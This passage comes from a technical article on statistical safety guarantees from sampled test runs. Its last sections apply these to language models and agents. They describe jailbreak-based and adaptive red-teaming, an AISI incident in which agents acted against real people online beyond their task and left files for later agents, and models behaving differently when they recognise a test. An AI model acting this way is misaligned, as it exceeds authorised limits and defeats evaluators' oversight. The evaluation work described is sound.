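√(2V ln(2/c)/n) + 7 ln(2/c)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − c, where V is the measured variance. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance and has to allow for the worst case. If about 1% of runs fail, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.01 above the measured one takes about 2,100 runs with the Bernstein inequality and 15,000 with Hoeffding's.

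Weng and colleagues tried the method on the car in NADE and on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In one study, the humanoid repeatedly moved its hand back to a reference point. In another, it walked at randomly commanded speeds and turning rates, and received an error score between 0 and 1.

| Study | Interval width | Tests per trial | Matching results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash risk in NADE | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | About 80 times fewer than the original average | 95 of 100 pairs |
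| Hand position | 0.19 mm | 598 to 601 | 196 of 200 trials |
| Walking, simulated | 0.076 | 442 in the shortest adaptive trial, up to 650 with ordinary sampling | 40 of 40 trials |
| Walking, physical robot | 0.076 | 222 and 240 | Both trials |

The hand-position test comes from ISO 9283, an international standard for industrial robot arms, which recommends 20 to 50 measurements per reference point. The UR10e, an industrial arm, gave nearly identical averages in three trials of the standard procedure, but the humanoid's averages varied substantially even with 250 measurements. The new method needed about 600 measurements, compared with 700 in the researchers' extended version of the standard test. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't inherently more efficient here, because no choice of test positions would speed it up much.

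Two walking trials on the physical robot, run seven days apart, both gave an error score of 0.39, though one used a fixed test distribution and the other an adaptive one. The new definition is meant to allow this kind of agreement between different sampling methods, but two trials are too few to measure how often it happens.

### Gaps in the 2025 guarantee

The large saving in NADE depends on an error in the paper's stopping formula. Maurer and Pontil's inequality is for results between 0 and 1. For results between 0 and R, the second term must be multiplied by R, but Weng and colleagues multiply it by R². In NADE they set R to 0.0001, so the term is 10,000 times too small. With the correct term, their settings require at least 412,000 tests, more than four times as many as the longest original trial. Reducing R to the largest weighted result in the experiments, about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, would lower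 the second term's requirement to about 1,400 tests, but this isn't safe because R has to cover results that haven't occurred yet. The error doesn't affect the hand-position study, whose 600 or so measurements fit the correct formula. The printed formula would require more than 3,000.

The claim of 90% repeatability also has a gap, because the derivation treats the probability that two estimates are less than one interval width apart as the probability that they fall in the same interval. Two estimates half a width apart meet the first condition, but a randomly placed boundary separates them half the time. Correcting this, while keeping the paper's own assumption about how the estimates spread, lowers the guarantee to about 53% for NADE and 58% for the humanoid. The observed agreement was much higher, probably because most estimates differed from the true value by much less than γ. But all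 the trials in a comparison used the same grid, so the results don't show how often a grid with a different offset would have split them. If the organiser chooses the grid by hand, which the paper allows, a system on a boundary has no protection against such splits.

The procedure also stops as soon as the measured variance is low enough, but the Bernstein inequality requires the number of tests to be chosen in advance. Chen and Weng's later method solves this problem. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the next result at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. At fair odds, the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The tester rules out every value at which the gambler reaches 20 dollars, and the remaining values form a 95% interval that is valid after every test. A laboratory could therefore stop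 once this interval is narrow enough and round its midpoint to the shared grid.

### The accuracy lost to rounding

Weng and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and repeatability with a procedure that ignores the data and always reports the middle of the scale, which makes it perfectly repeatable but useless. Wide intervals can be nearly as uninformative. The humanoid hand's interval of 0.19 mm is about eleven times the industrial arm's average displacement of 0.017 mm, so a test with the same settings could not distinguish that arm from one several times worse.

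Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. The walking robot's error score was 0.47 in the simulator and 0.39 on the physical robot. Each value has a stated error of up to 0.078, so the true scores could be equal, although Weng and colleagues call the difference a clear discrepancy. The reported values are about one interval width apart, normally the smallest difference the grid can show.

When a regulator sets a threshold, laboratories that share a grid will probably reach the same verdict, but that verdict may depend on the grid's offset. The braking car's true rate is 13.3%. With intervals of 1.85 percentage points and a threshold of 13%, about a third of the possible offsets would put its reported rate below the threshold, and nearly all laboratories would then pass it. A regulator can see such borderline cases if the laboratories also publish their unrounded estimates with confidence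 intervals.

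## Other guarantees from sampled scenarios

A run that ends a centimetre short of the obstacle and a run that ends ten metres short both count as passes. A tester who also records the distance can bound the safety margin without more runs. Other methods use sampled runs to fit a formula for the safe region or to predict the outcome of new runs.

### A bound on the safety margin

In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) give each run a margin that is negative if the run violates its specification. For the braking car, the margin can be d − v²/10, the distance left when the car stops. They then bound the margin's value-at-risk, which is the value that at most a share ε of runs fall below. The measure comes from finance, where a bank's daily value-at-risk at the 1% level is the loss it exceeds on at most 1% of days.

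The tester doesn't need to know how the margins are distributed, because the worst of N sampled margins can serve as the bound. Let q be the margin that exactly a share ε of runs fall below. The worst sampled margin is too high only if all N runs have margins above q, and

P(all N margins are above q) = (1 − ε)^N.

The required number of runs is therefore the same as for the zero-failure bound, for example 459 for ε = 0.01 at 99% confidence.

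Suppose the tester starts the braking car at random speeds up to 20 m/s and random distances between 40 and 100 metres, and the smallest margin in 459 runs is 4 metres. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of such starts leave the car less than 4 metres to spare. The true share is 0.17%. The zero-failure bound would show only that at most 1% end in a collision. But the margin bound doesn't limit how far below 4 metres the remaining runs can fall. A car that starts at 40 metres and 20 m/s stops with no distance to spare, and if the brakes sometimes failed completely, the remaining runs could all be crashes.

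Akella and colleagues tried the method on simulated wheeled robots. Three robots had 30 seconds to reach random targets while staying at least 15 centimetres apart. A tolerance of 2.75% at 99.9999% confidence requires 496 runs, and they made 500. The worst margin was about 1 centimetre, and only 0.13% of 20,000 further runs had a smaller one. They repeated the procedure 50 times, and the share of runs below the worst sampled margin never exceeded 1.14%. With six robots, 500 runs were also enough, as the share never exceeded 1.46%.

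In one of the repetitions with three robots, however, the bound was −2.26 metres. A collision can't produce such a low value, because the margin for separation can't fall below −0.15, its value when two robots are zero metres apart. One robot must have stayed more than 2 metres from its target. At least 97.25% of runs have a margin of −2.26 or more, but this doesn't show that any of them succeed. A tester can guard against a single bad run by deciding in advance to use the second-worst margin. At ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence, this raises the number of runs required from 459 to 662.

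### Fitting a rule to sampled constraints

The worst-margin bound is the simplest case of scenario optimization, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in 2006. In scenario optimization, a "scenario" is one sampled constraint in an optimization problem. The constraint can come from a test scenario, but some constraints involve no test. For example, *Probabilistic stabilizability certificates for a class of black-box linear systems* (Fabiani, Margellos and Goulart, 2021) samples possible values of an unknown parameter in a system's equations and treats each value as a scenario.

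Suppose a tester wants a simple rule for the braking car's safe distance, of the form d ≥ a + b·v. The tester brakes the car from N random speeds on an open track and measures each stopping distance Dᵢ. A computer then looks for the line that is as low as possible on average but not below any measured distance:

minimize a + 10b, subject to a + b·vᵢ ≥ Dᵢ for i = 1, …, N.

The 10 is the average speed in m/s. Each run contributes one constraint. Because the stopping distance rises more and more steeply with speed, the best line passes through the results of the slowest and fastest runs. The tester could delete any other run without changing the line. Constraints whose removal changes the answer are called support constraints. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains that a convex problem, where any blend of two permitted answers is also permitted, has at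 most as many support constraints as adjustable numbers.

The quantity to bound is the violation probability V, here the probability that the stopping distance from a new random speed lies above the line. It can be large when there are few samples. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates this with an answer that satisfies five sampled constraints but violates a new one with probability 20%. For a convex problem with m adjustable numbers, Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that

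P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

With m = 1, this is (1 − ε)^N, the worst-margin bound. The line has two coefficients, so reaching ε = 0.01 at 99% confidence takes 662 runs. A rule with five coefficients would take about 1,160. The fitted line is close to d = 2v and admits about 80% of the rectangle of starts. The rule that requires 40 metres at every speed admits 60%, and the true safe region covers nearly 87%.

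The tester chose this line after seeing the data, which would normally invalidate a test on the same runs. The bound remains valid because only two runs determine the line. Pick any two runs in advance, say the seventh and the twelfth, and fit a line to them alone. The other N − 2 runs are independent of that line. If its violation probability is above ε, they all lie on or below it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−2). The final line must be one of the C(N, 2) lines that a pair of runs can determine, so the probability that it is a bad one is at most

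C(N, 2) · (1 − ε)^(N−2).

This simple argument requires about 1,900 runs, and Campi and Garatti's sharper one reduces the number to 662.

If the problem isn't convex, the number of support constraints may exceed m. The tester can instead count them after solving the problem. Fabiani and colleagues use a bound of this kind, in which the tolerance depends on the number s of samples that are enough to reproduce the answer. One formula that meets their condition is

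ε(s) = 1 − [β / (N · C(N, s))]^(1/(N−s)).

The formula comes from the same counting argument, with an error probability of β/N for each possible value of s. For the line fitted to 662 runs, s is 2 and the formula gives a tolerance of 3.5% instead of 1%. According to *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025), the computing time for counting typically grows exponentially with the number of samples. But the count can provide a lower limit on the violation probability as well as an upper one, as in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026).

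### Barrier functions from observed steps

The convex method that Wu and colleagues published in 2025 uses scenario optimization to find a region that a system rarely leaves. It fits a barrier function h, similar to the one in the two robots' controller but adapted to discrete time steps. The function must be negative outside the permitted region X and satisfy

h(f(x)) ≥ γ · h(x) for every state x in X,

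where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If h is zero or positive in one state, it is therefore zero or positive in the next, so the states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant set.

For a system without control inputs, the method works as follows:

1. Draw N states uniformly from X and run the system for one step from each.
2. Choose a template for h, such as a polynomial with m unknown coefficients. Each observed step then gives one linear constraint on the coefficients.
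3. Solve a linear program that allows every constraint the same amount of slack and makes this slack as small as possible.
4. If the slack is zero, solve a second linear program that chooses, among the remaining solutions, one with a large set.

If the tester samples N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m + 1) states, then with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of X violates the condition on h. The 1 in the formula accounts for the slack. As with Wang and Jungers's sets, the share of the set's own states that leave it can be larger, up to ε divided by the fraction of X that the set fills.

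The formula doesn't contain the number of state variables. Wu and colleagues used 27,611 states both for an oscillator with two variables and for a model with twelve, at ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−20. Both needed the same number of states because a polynomial of degree 12 in two variables and one of degree 2 in twelve variables both have 91 coefficients. A polynomial of degree 12 in twelve variables has 2.7 million coefficients and would require about 541 million states. The method therefore avoids needing more states as the dimension grows only if a simple template is good enough.

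On the oscillator, a tolerance of 0.3 gave a set that filled 66% of X, but the guarantee covered only 55% of its states. With a tolerance of 0.01, the set filled 54% of X and at least 98% of its states stayed inside for the next step. For the twelve-variable model, the set filled 79% of X, and for at least 98.7% of its states some control input keeps the system inside. The twelve-variable result is useful to an engineer who is still designing the controller, but it doesn't show that a finished product's controller would choose such an input.

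The condition on h is also stricter than invariance requires, because it applies to states outside the set. For the braking car, h = d − v²/10 describes the safe region exactly but fails the condition at every unsafe start, where h is negative and would have to rise towards zero. The linear program therefore has to find a less natural function, which may give a smaller set.

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes two other ways to get a barrier from data, one based on Lipschitz constants and the other on known structure in the system. Both require knowledge that a black-box tester may not have. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) therefore also covers only one step, and describes stronger guarantees as generally infeasible when such constants are unknown. *LUCID* instead calculates a lower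 bound on the probability that a system starting in a given set of states stays safe for a given number of steps, but it needs observations of the full state.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a fast model, often a small neural network, that predicts the tested system's margin in a given scenario. Feng and colleagues used a surrogate to decide which manoeuvres to test. A surrogate can also support a guarantee if the tester measures how wrong it is. The tester trains it on some runs, draws 459 new scenarios, and records the largest gap λ between the predicted and the measured margin. By the worst-margin argument, the tester can then be 99% confident that the gap exceeds λ in at most 1% of scenarios. Researchers call such a statement "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the 99% confidence and "approximately" to the 1% tolerance.

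The tester can read the surrogate's weights, so white-box methods can check it over the whole range of scenarios. The tester counts the real system as safe wherever the predicted margin is at least λ. Suppose the surrogate for the braking car puts the stopping distance at v²/9 instead of v²/10. Its error is largest at full speed, so λ is about 4.4 metres. The tester then accepts starts with d ≥ v²/9 + 4.4, which make up 81% of the rectangle.

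One value of λ has to cover every scenario, so a fault in a few of them can sharply reduce the accepted share. If a sensor fault made the surrogate wrong by 50 metres in one run out of fifty, λ would almost certainly rise to 50 and the accepted share would fall to 35%. The tester must also measure λ on runs not used in training, because a large network can fit its training runs almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

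### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also starts from a finished predictor and a score for each run, such as the gap between prediction and measurement. The tester collects the scores of N calibration runs and uses a high one as the limit for the next run. If all N + 1 runs are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest score (ignoring ties). The next run's score therefore exceeds all the calibration scores with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 1% for 99 calibration runs.

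The surrogate's error bound took 459 runs for the same 1%, but it gave a stronger guarantee. The conformal figure is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. Any one set of 99 runs has a 37% chance (0.99^99) of giving a limit that more than 1% of future runs exceed. A tester who calibrates once and then releases a product needs a guarantee for that particular set, which again takes 459 runs for 99% confidence.

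*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that the two theories overlap. Finding the limit is a scenario program with one adjustable number, in which the tester discards the r highest scores. On average, a share (r + 1)/(N + 1) of new scores exceeds the limit. This share varies between calibration sets, and the probability that it is above ε is the sum in Campi and Garatti's formula, taken up to i = r.

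They also use conformal prediction to bound the average violation probability for scenario programs with m adjustable numbers. A new sample can violate the answer fitted to N samples only if it would be a support constraint once added to them. At most m of the N + 1 samples are support constraints, and the new one is as likely as any other to be one, so the average is at most m/(N + 1). For the line fitted to 662 braking runs, this bound is 0.3%.

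In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compared the methods on the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a chaotic system. They fitted an ellipse to the states that the system can reach by a given time and bounded the share of runs that end outside it. All the bounds have an error probability of 10^−9. With 1,500 fresh runs, the bound was 2.3% on average from an exact binomial limit and 2.8% from conformal prediction. With 15,000 runs, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. The conformal bound is looser because the number of runs outside the ellipse isn't known in advance, so the bound has to hold for every possible number at once.

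Dietrich and colleagues also conclude that conformal prediction needs more data than scenario optimization, but the difference they found comes from the settings they used, not from conformal prediction itself. With 72,347 samples, the two methods gave nearly identical sets. With 1,047 samples, conformal prediction reduced the ellipse's volume by 3.2 units and scenario optimization by only 0.2, but conformal prediction discarded the 51 highest scores, while the scenario program discarded 6. O'Sullivan and colleagues' result implies that discarding the same number would give the same set and the same guarantee.

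### The guarantees compared

All of these methods need a fixed system and a fixed test distribution, and the last column lists what else each one requires.

| Method | What it bounds | Do the runs needed grow with dimension? | Time covered | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Probability that a run fails | No | Length of a run | A clear definition of failure |
| Almost-safe set | Probability of leaving the set from a random cell centre | Not for the final test, but the search may need many more | Length of a run | Free choice of starting state, and a set fixed before the final test |
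| Worst sampled margin | Share of runs with a smaller margin | No | Length of a run | A margin for every run |
| Scenario optimization | Share of new constraints that the fitted answer violates | Only if the answer needs more coefficients | Whatever one constraint covers | A convex problem, or a count of the support constraints |
| Barrier function (Wu and colleagues) | Share of the set's states that leave it | Only if the template needs more coefficients | One step | Full view of the state, and a suitable template |
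| Surrogate with an error limit | Share of scenarios with a larger prediction error | Not for the error check, but training may need more | Length of a run | Fresh runs for the error check, and a surrogate simple enough to verify |
| Conformal prediction | Probability that the next run exceeds the limit | No | Length of a run | A predictor fixed before calibration |

Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend the binomial limit from fresh runs when the set already exists, because the limit is tight and requires few assumptions. They prefer scenario optimization when the tester still has to fit the set, because the same samples can be used to fit the set and to support its guarantee.

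## Language models and AI agents as black-box systems

A language model is a neural network that generates text. Outside testers can usually only send it text and read its replies. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands or opening web pages. Testers can treat both as black boxes, and each part of a driving test has a counterpart in tests of these systems.

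| Part of the test | Braking car | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Starting speed and distance | Opening prompt and a rule for what the user writes next | Task, files and network |
| Test policy | None needed | Simulated user | Simulated users, tools and websites |
| Run | Sequence of speeds and distances | Transcript | Log of messages, commands and results |
| Failure set | Every state with d < 0 | Answers that a judge labels harmful | Actions that a judge labels forbidden |

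The disturbances are mostly the random sampling of the model's words, so the same prompt can lead to different transcripts. A judge, usually another program, has to decide whether an answer is harmful, because no formula like d < 0 defines harm.

### Certificates for a stated distribution of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval to bound how often a model treats demographic groups alike. Each test takes a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as men or women, and puts the same randomly drawn prefix in front of each one. A bias detector then compares the answers. Some prefixes are random strings of word fragments, and others are random mixtures of known jailbreaks, which are texts written to get round a model's safety training.

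The researchers drew 50 prefixes for each set of prompts and calculated a 95% interval. For 250 sets about gender and professions, the average results for four of the nine models were:

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Unbiased with one fixed jailbreak | Bounds with random mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
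| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |

Testing GPT-4 with only the fixed jailbreak would have found almost no bias, but random variations of it produced a noticeable amount. The result for Claude is nearly the best that 50 samples can give, since even 50 unbiased results out of 50 would only show that the unbiased rate is at least 93%. The ranges in the table are averages of 250 separate intervals, and at 95% confidence, about a dozen could miss the true value.

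In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to whole conversations. They took 28 scenarios about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime, each with a harmful target the simulated user wants to reach. For each scenario, they collected 100 related but less harmful questions. They linked two questions if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) were similar but not nearly identical.

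A program then drew conversations from these questions in several ways. The simplest method picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak in front of each with 20% probability. Another follows the links between questions. An adaptive version tends to move towards the target after the model answers and away from it after a refusal. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each scenario and method, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the median 95% bounds on the probability of a harmful answer in the cybercrime scenarios.

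| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The bounds of 72.1% and 93.5% correspond to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. Nova Premier's 7.1% is the upper bound of the exact interval for zero harmful conversations.

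The bounds for Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b are much higher with the adaptive user, while those for DeepSeek-R1 are lower. A certificate therefore means little without an exact description of the simulated user and the prompts. *Lumos* (2025) lets a tester write this description as a program, and Claude wrote some of its example programs.

### A clean record and a million uses

If 2,995 independent runs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A rate just below that limit would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that at most one use in a million fails, the tester would need about 3 million runs without a failure. At a failure rate of one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million uses.

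A million test runs may be more than enough to represent years of use of one car. Language models in use, however, process billions of queries a day, while typical evaluations contain hundreds or thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, therefore tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in the evaluation.

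### Forecasting rare behaviours

Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each query in the evaluation produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply on the thousandth attempt. They study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

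Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For many probability distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of largest and smallest values) predicts that the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a·ψ + b,

where ψ is the score of Q(n) and the slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

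On this line, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and to 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to succeed about once in 60 attempts, although the worst in the evaluation succeeded only once in 10,000.

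Extending the line further magnifies small measurement errors. If the measured value for one query in 1,000 had been a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 would be roughly one success in 300 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. In most experiments they measured a query's elicitation probability as the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without generating any text. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

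Over a wider range of settings, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line fit. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

A tester without access to output probabilities has to sample many answers to each query. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But with 100 answers, an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ will almost always be estimated as zero, so this version of the method can't measure the very small probabilities in the example above.

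They also varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and forecast how often the model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers may not match behaviour in more open situations.

The forecasts depend on the straight line continuing beyond the data, and the largest test covered only three orders of magnitude. They aren't confidence bounds, so a tester who needs a guarantee still has to use the zero-failure bound. Unlike that bound, a forecast can indicate a risk of failure even when every answer in the evaluation was harmless.

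### Agents that can try again

An agent may attempt a task many times and keep part of its progress after each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that consist of several milestones in a fixed order. The tester sets up the situation at the start of each milestone and lets the agent try from there. If every attempt fails, how reassuring that is depends on how much progress the agent loses with each failure.

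An agent might fail all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If its chance of success were 8.8% per attempt at every milestone, all forty attempts would fail with probability 0.912^40, or about 2.5%. The tester therefore can't rule out success chances of up to about 8.8% at 97.5% confidence.

Suppose the agent may make 169 attempts in use, each covering one milestone. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run could start at any of 166 attempts, each time with probability 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006, so the chance of completing the task is at most about 1%. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough, and the chance exceeds 1% after only 11 attempts. The same forty failures therefore support a 1% limit on the risk for 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but for only ten if they don't.

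Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent's chance at each milestone is never higher in use than in the test, whatever happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test doesn't check it. In their example, there is a probability r that a hidden factor makes every attempt in a campaign succeed, and otherwise every attempt fails. With r = 10%, each milestone looks 10% likely in separate tests. If the milestones were independent, the agent would reach two of them on the first attempt at each 1% of the time, but here it does so 10% of the time.

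### Ten of 122 agent runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet, which their task did not authorise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122, or 8.2%. Only one of the ten involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the runs had been independent, the exact intervals would be:

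| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10.0–36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1–14.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0–8.0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 4.0–14.6% |

The overall rate depends on AISI's mix of models and would have been higher with a larger share of Mythos 5 runs. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. The intervals therefore apply only to this evaluation and not to the models as customers use them. AISI says it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

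The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and files on the internet with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty, and the counts alone aren't enough to work out by how much.

### Clustered prompts and fallible judges

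Test prompts often come in groups. Suppose a tester writes 100 requests, rewords each one 30 times and sees no failures in the 3,000 runs. If the model reacts the same way to every version of a request, the test contains only 100 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3% at 95% confidence, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give. If the versions sometimes lead to different outcomes, the bound is between these two figures.

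The certificates for conversations avoid this problem by covering only a fixed set of questions. Wang and colleagues draw their 50 conversations independently, but every question in a scenario comes from the same 100. Sampling more conversations would tighten the bound for those questions but give no information about others.

The judge adds errors that the confidence interval doesn't include. Let r be the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the judge misses, and a the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then, on average,

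r · (1 − m) + (1 − r) · a.

Suppose the true failure rate is r = 0.1%, and the judge misses m = 20% of failures and wrongly flags a = 1% of harmless runs. It then flags about 1.1% of all runs, and 93% of those are harmless. People can correct these false alarms by reading the few flagged transcripts. Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among the thousands of runs that the judge passed.

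If a judge misses 20% of failures at random, the tester needs about 3,740 clean runs instead of 2,995 for the same 0.1% limit. More runs don't help if the judge always misses one kind of failure, such as harmful answers in a language it handles badly.

The bounds in Chaudhary and colleagues' certificates apply to bias flagged by their detector. They found that the detector agreed with human opinion in 76% of cases. That figure doesn't separate missed bias from false alarms, so a tester can't use it alone to correct the certificates.

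### Users, updates and recognised tests

A chatbot's users adapt to it. Wang and colleagues' test adapts its questions to refusals within one conversation, but people also remember which prompts worked and share them. If a successful prompt makes up one in 10,000 test prompts and later one in 100 real ones, it is 100 times as common in use as in testing, and the bound for shifted distributions loosens by the same factor. Jones and colleagues leave such shifts out of their forecasts and acknowledge that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model.

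Changing a model or the filters around it makes the old test record out of date, as a software update does for a car. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemini with its safety filters off, so their results describe the model alone. Wang and colleagues tested Nova Premier with its built-in filters, and they attribute its low rates largely to those filters.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose it recognises 90% of test scenarios and never fails in those, but fails in 1% of the scenarios it believes are real. Its failure rate is then 0.1% in the test and 1% in use. If it recognises every test, no number of test runs without a failure puts an upper bound on its failure rate in use. The cues that reveal a test are part of the scenario, so real use then lies outside the support of the test distribution.

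A model that recognizes a test could also behave worse in it than in real use, if it takes more risks because it believes nothing is real. AISI considered this possibility for the agents in its July test, but could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. The results of AISI's analysis so far are mixed.

### Looking for a state space

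None of these certificates describes a safe set. A tester searching for a safe set needs a state, a distance between states, and cells small enough for their centres to be informative.

For a chatbot without a separate memory, the state can be the whole conversation so far. The next message then depends only on the state and on random choices, as the theory requires. The tester can also start from any state by giving the model a prepared conversation.

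A conversation only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. A set that contains only conversations of up to five turns can't be invariant, because a sixth turn leaves it. The number of states also grows quickly with each turn. With 100 questions and no repetition, there are about 9 billion possible sequences of five questions, before counting the answers. An agent's state also includes files, accounts and websites, and the tester can't reset the public internet between runs.

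A useful distance is just as hard to define. "Delete the backups" and "Don't delete the backups" differ by one word but call for opposite actions. A tester would learn little from a cell that contained both, however well the model behaved at its centre. The links between questions in Wang and colleagues' test provide a kind of distance, based on embeddings, but the researchers use it to choose the next question, not to extend a result from one question to its neighbours. Their formal state also records only which questions the user has asked, not the model's answers.

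*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) divides the embedding space into regions called modes. It bounds the risk within each mode and the risk of moving between modes, then looks for the worst possible path. This method is meant to improve on a simpler bound, which raises the lowest single-turn safety probability to the power of the number of turns. With 99% per turn, the simpler bound falls to 82% after 20 turns. In tests on six language models, the measured safety was higher than the certified bounds, which is consistent with valid bounds but doesn't show how tight they are. A black-box tester would have trouble finding the lowest probability over all states, because random sampling only bounds an average.

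*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows why the latest message alone doesn't describe the state. Every turn can have an acceptable risk score while the conversation as a whole drifts towards something unsafe. The paper proposes a monitor that tracks how far the topic has shifted and how much sensitive information has accumulated. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) instead measures the length and complexity of the conversation that leads to a harmful answer, which is closer to a safety margin than to a state.

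A tester could use a few such measurements as the dimensions of a safe-set search, much as researchers described a walking robot by two or three variables. This would make the search feasible, but everything else in the conversation would count as disturbance. Two conversations with the same drift and the same amount of sensitive information would fall in the same cell, even if one user wanted to repair a computer and the other wanted to break into one.
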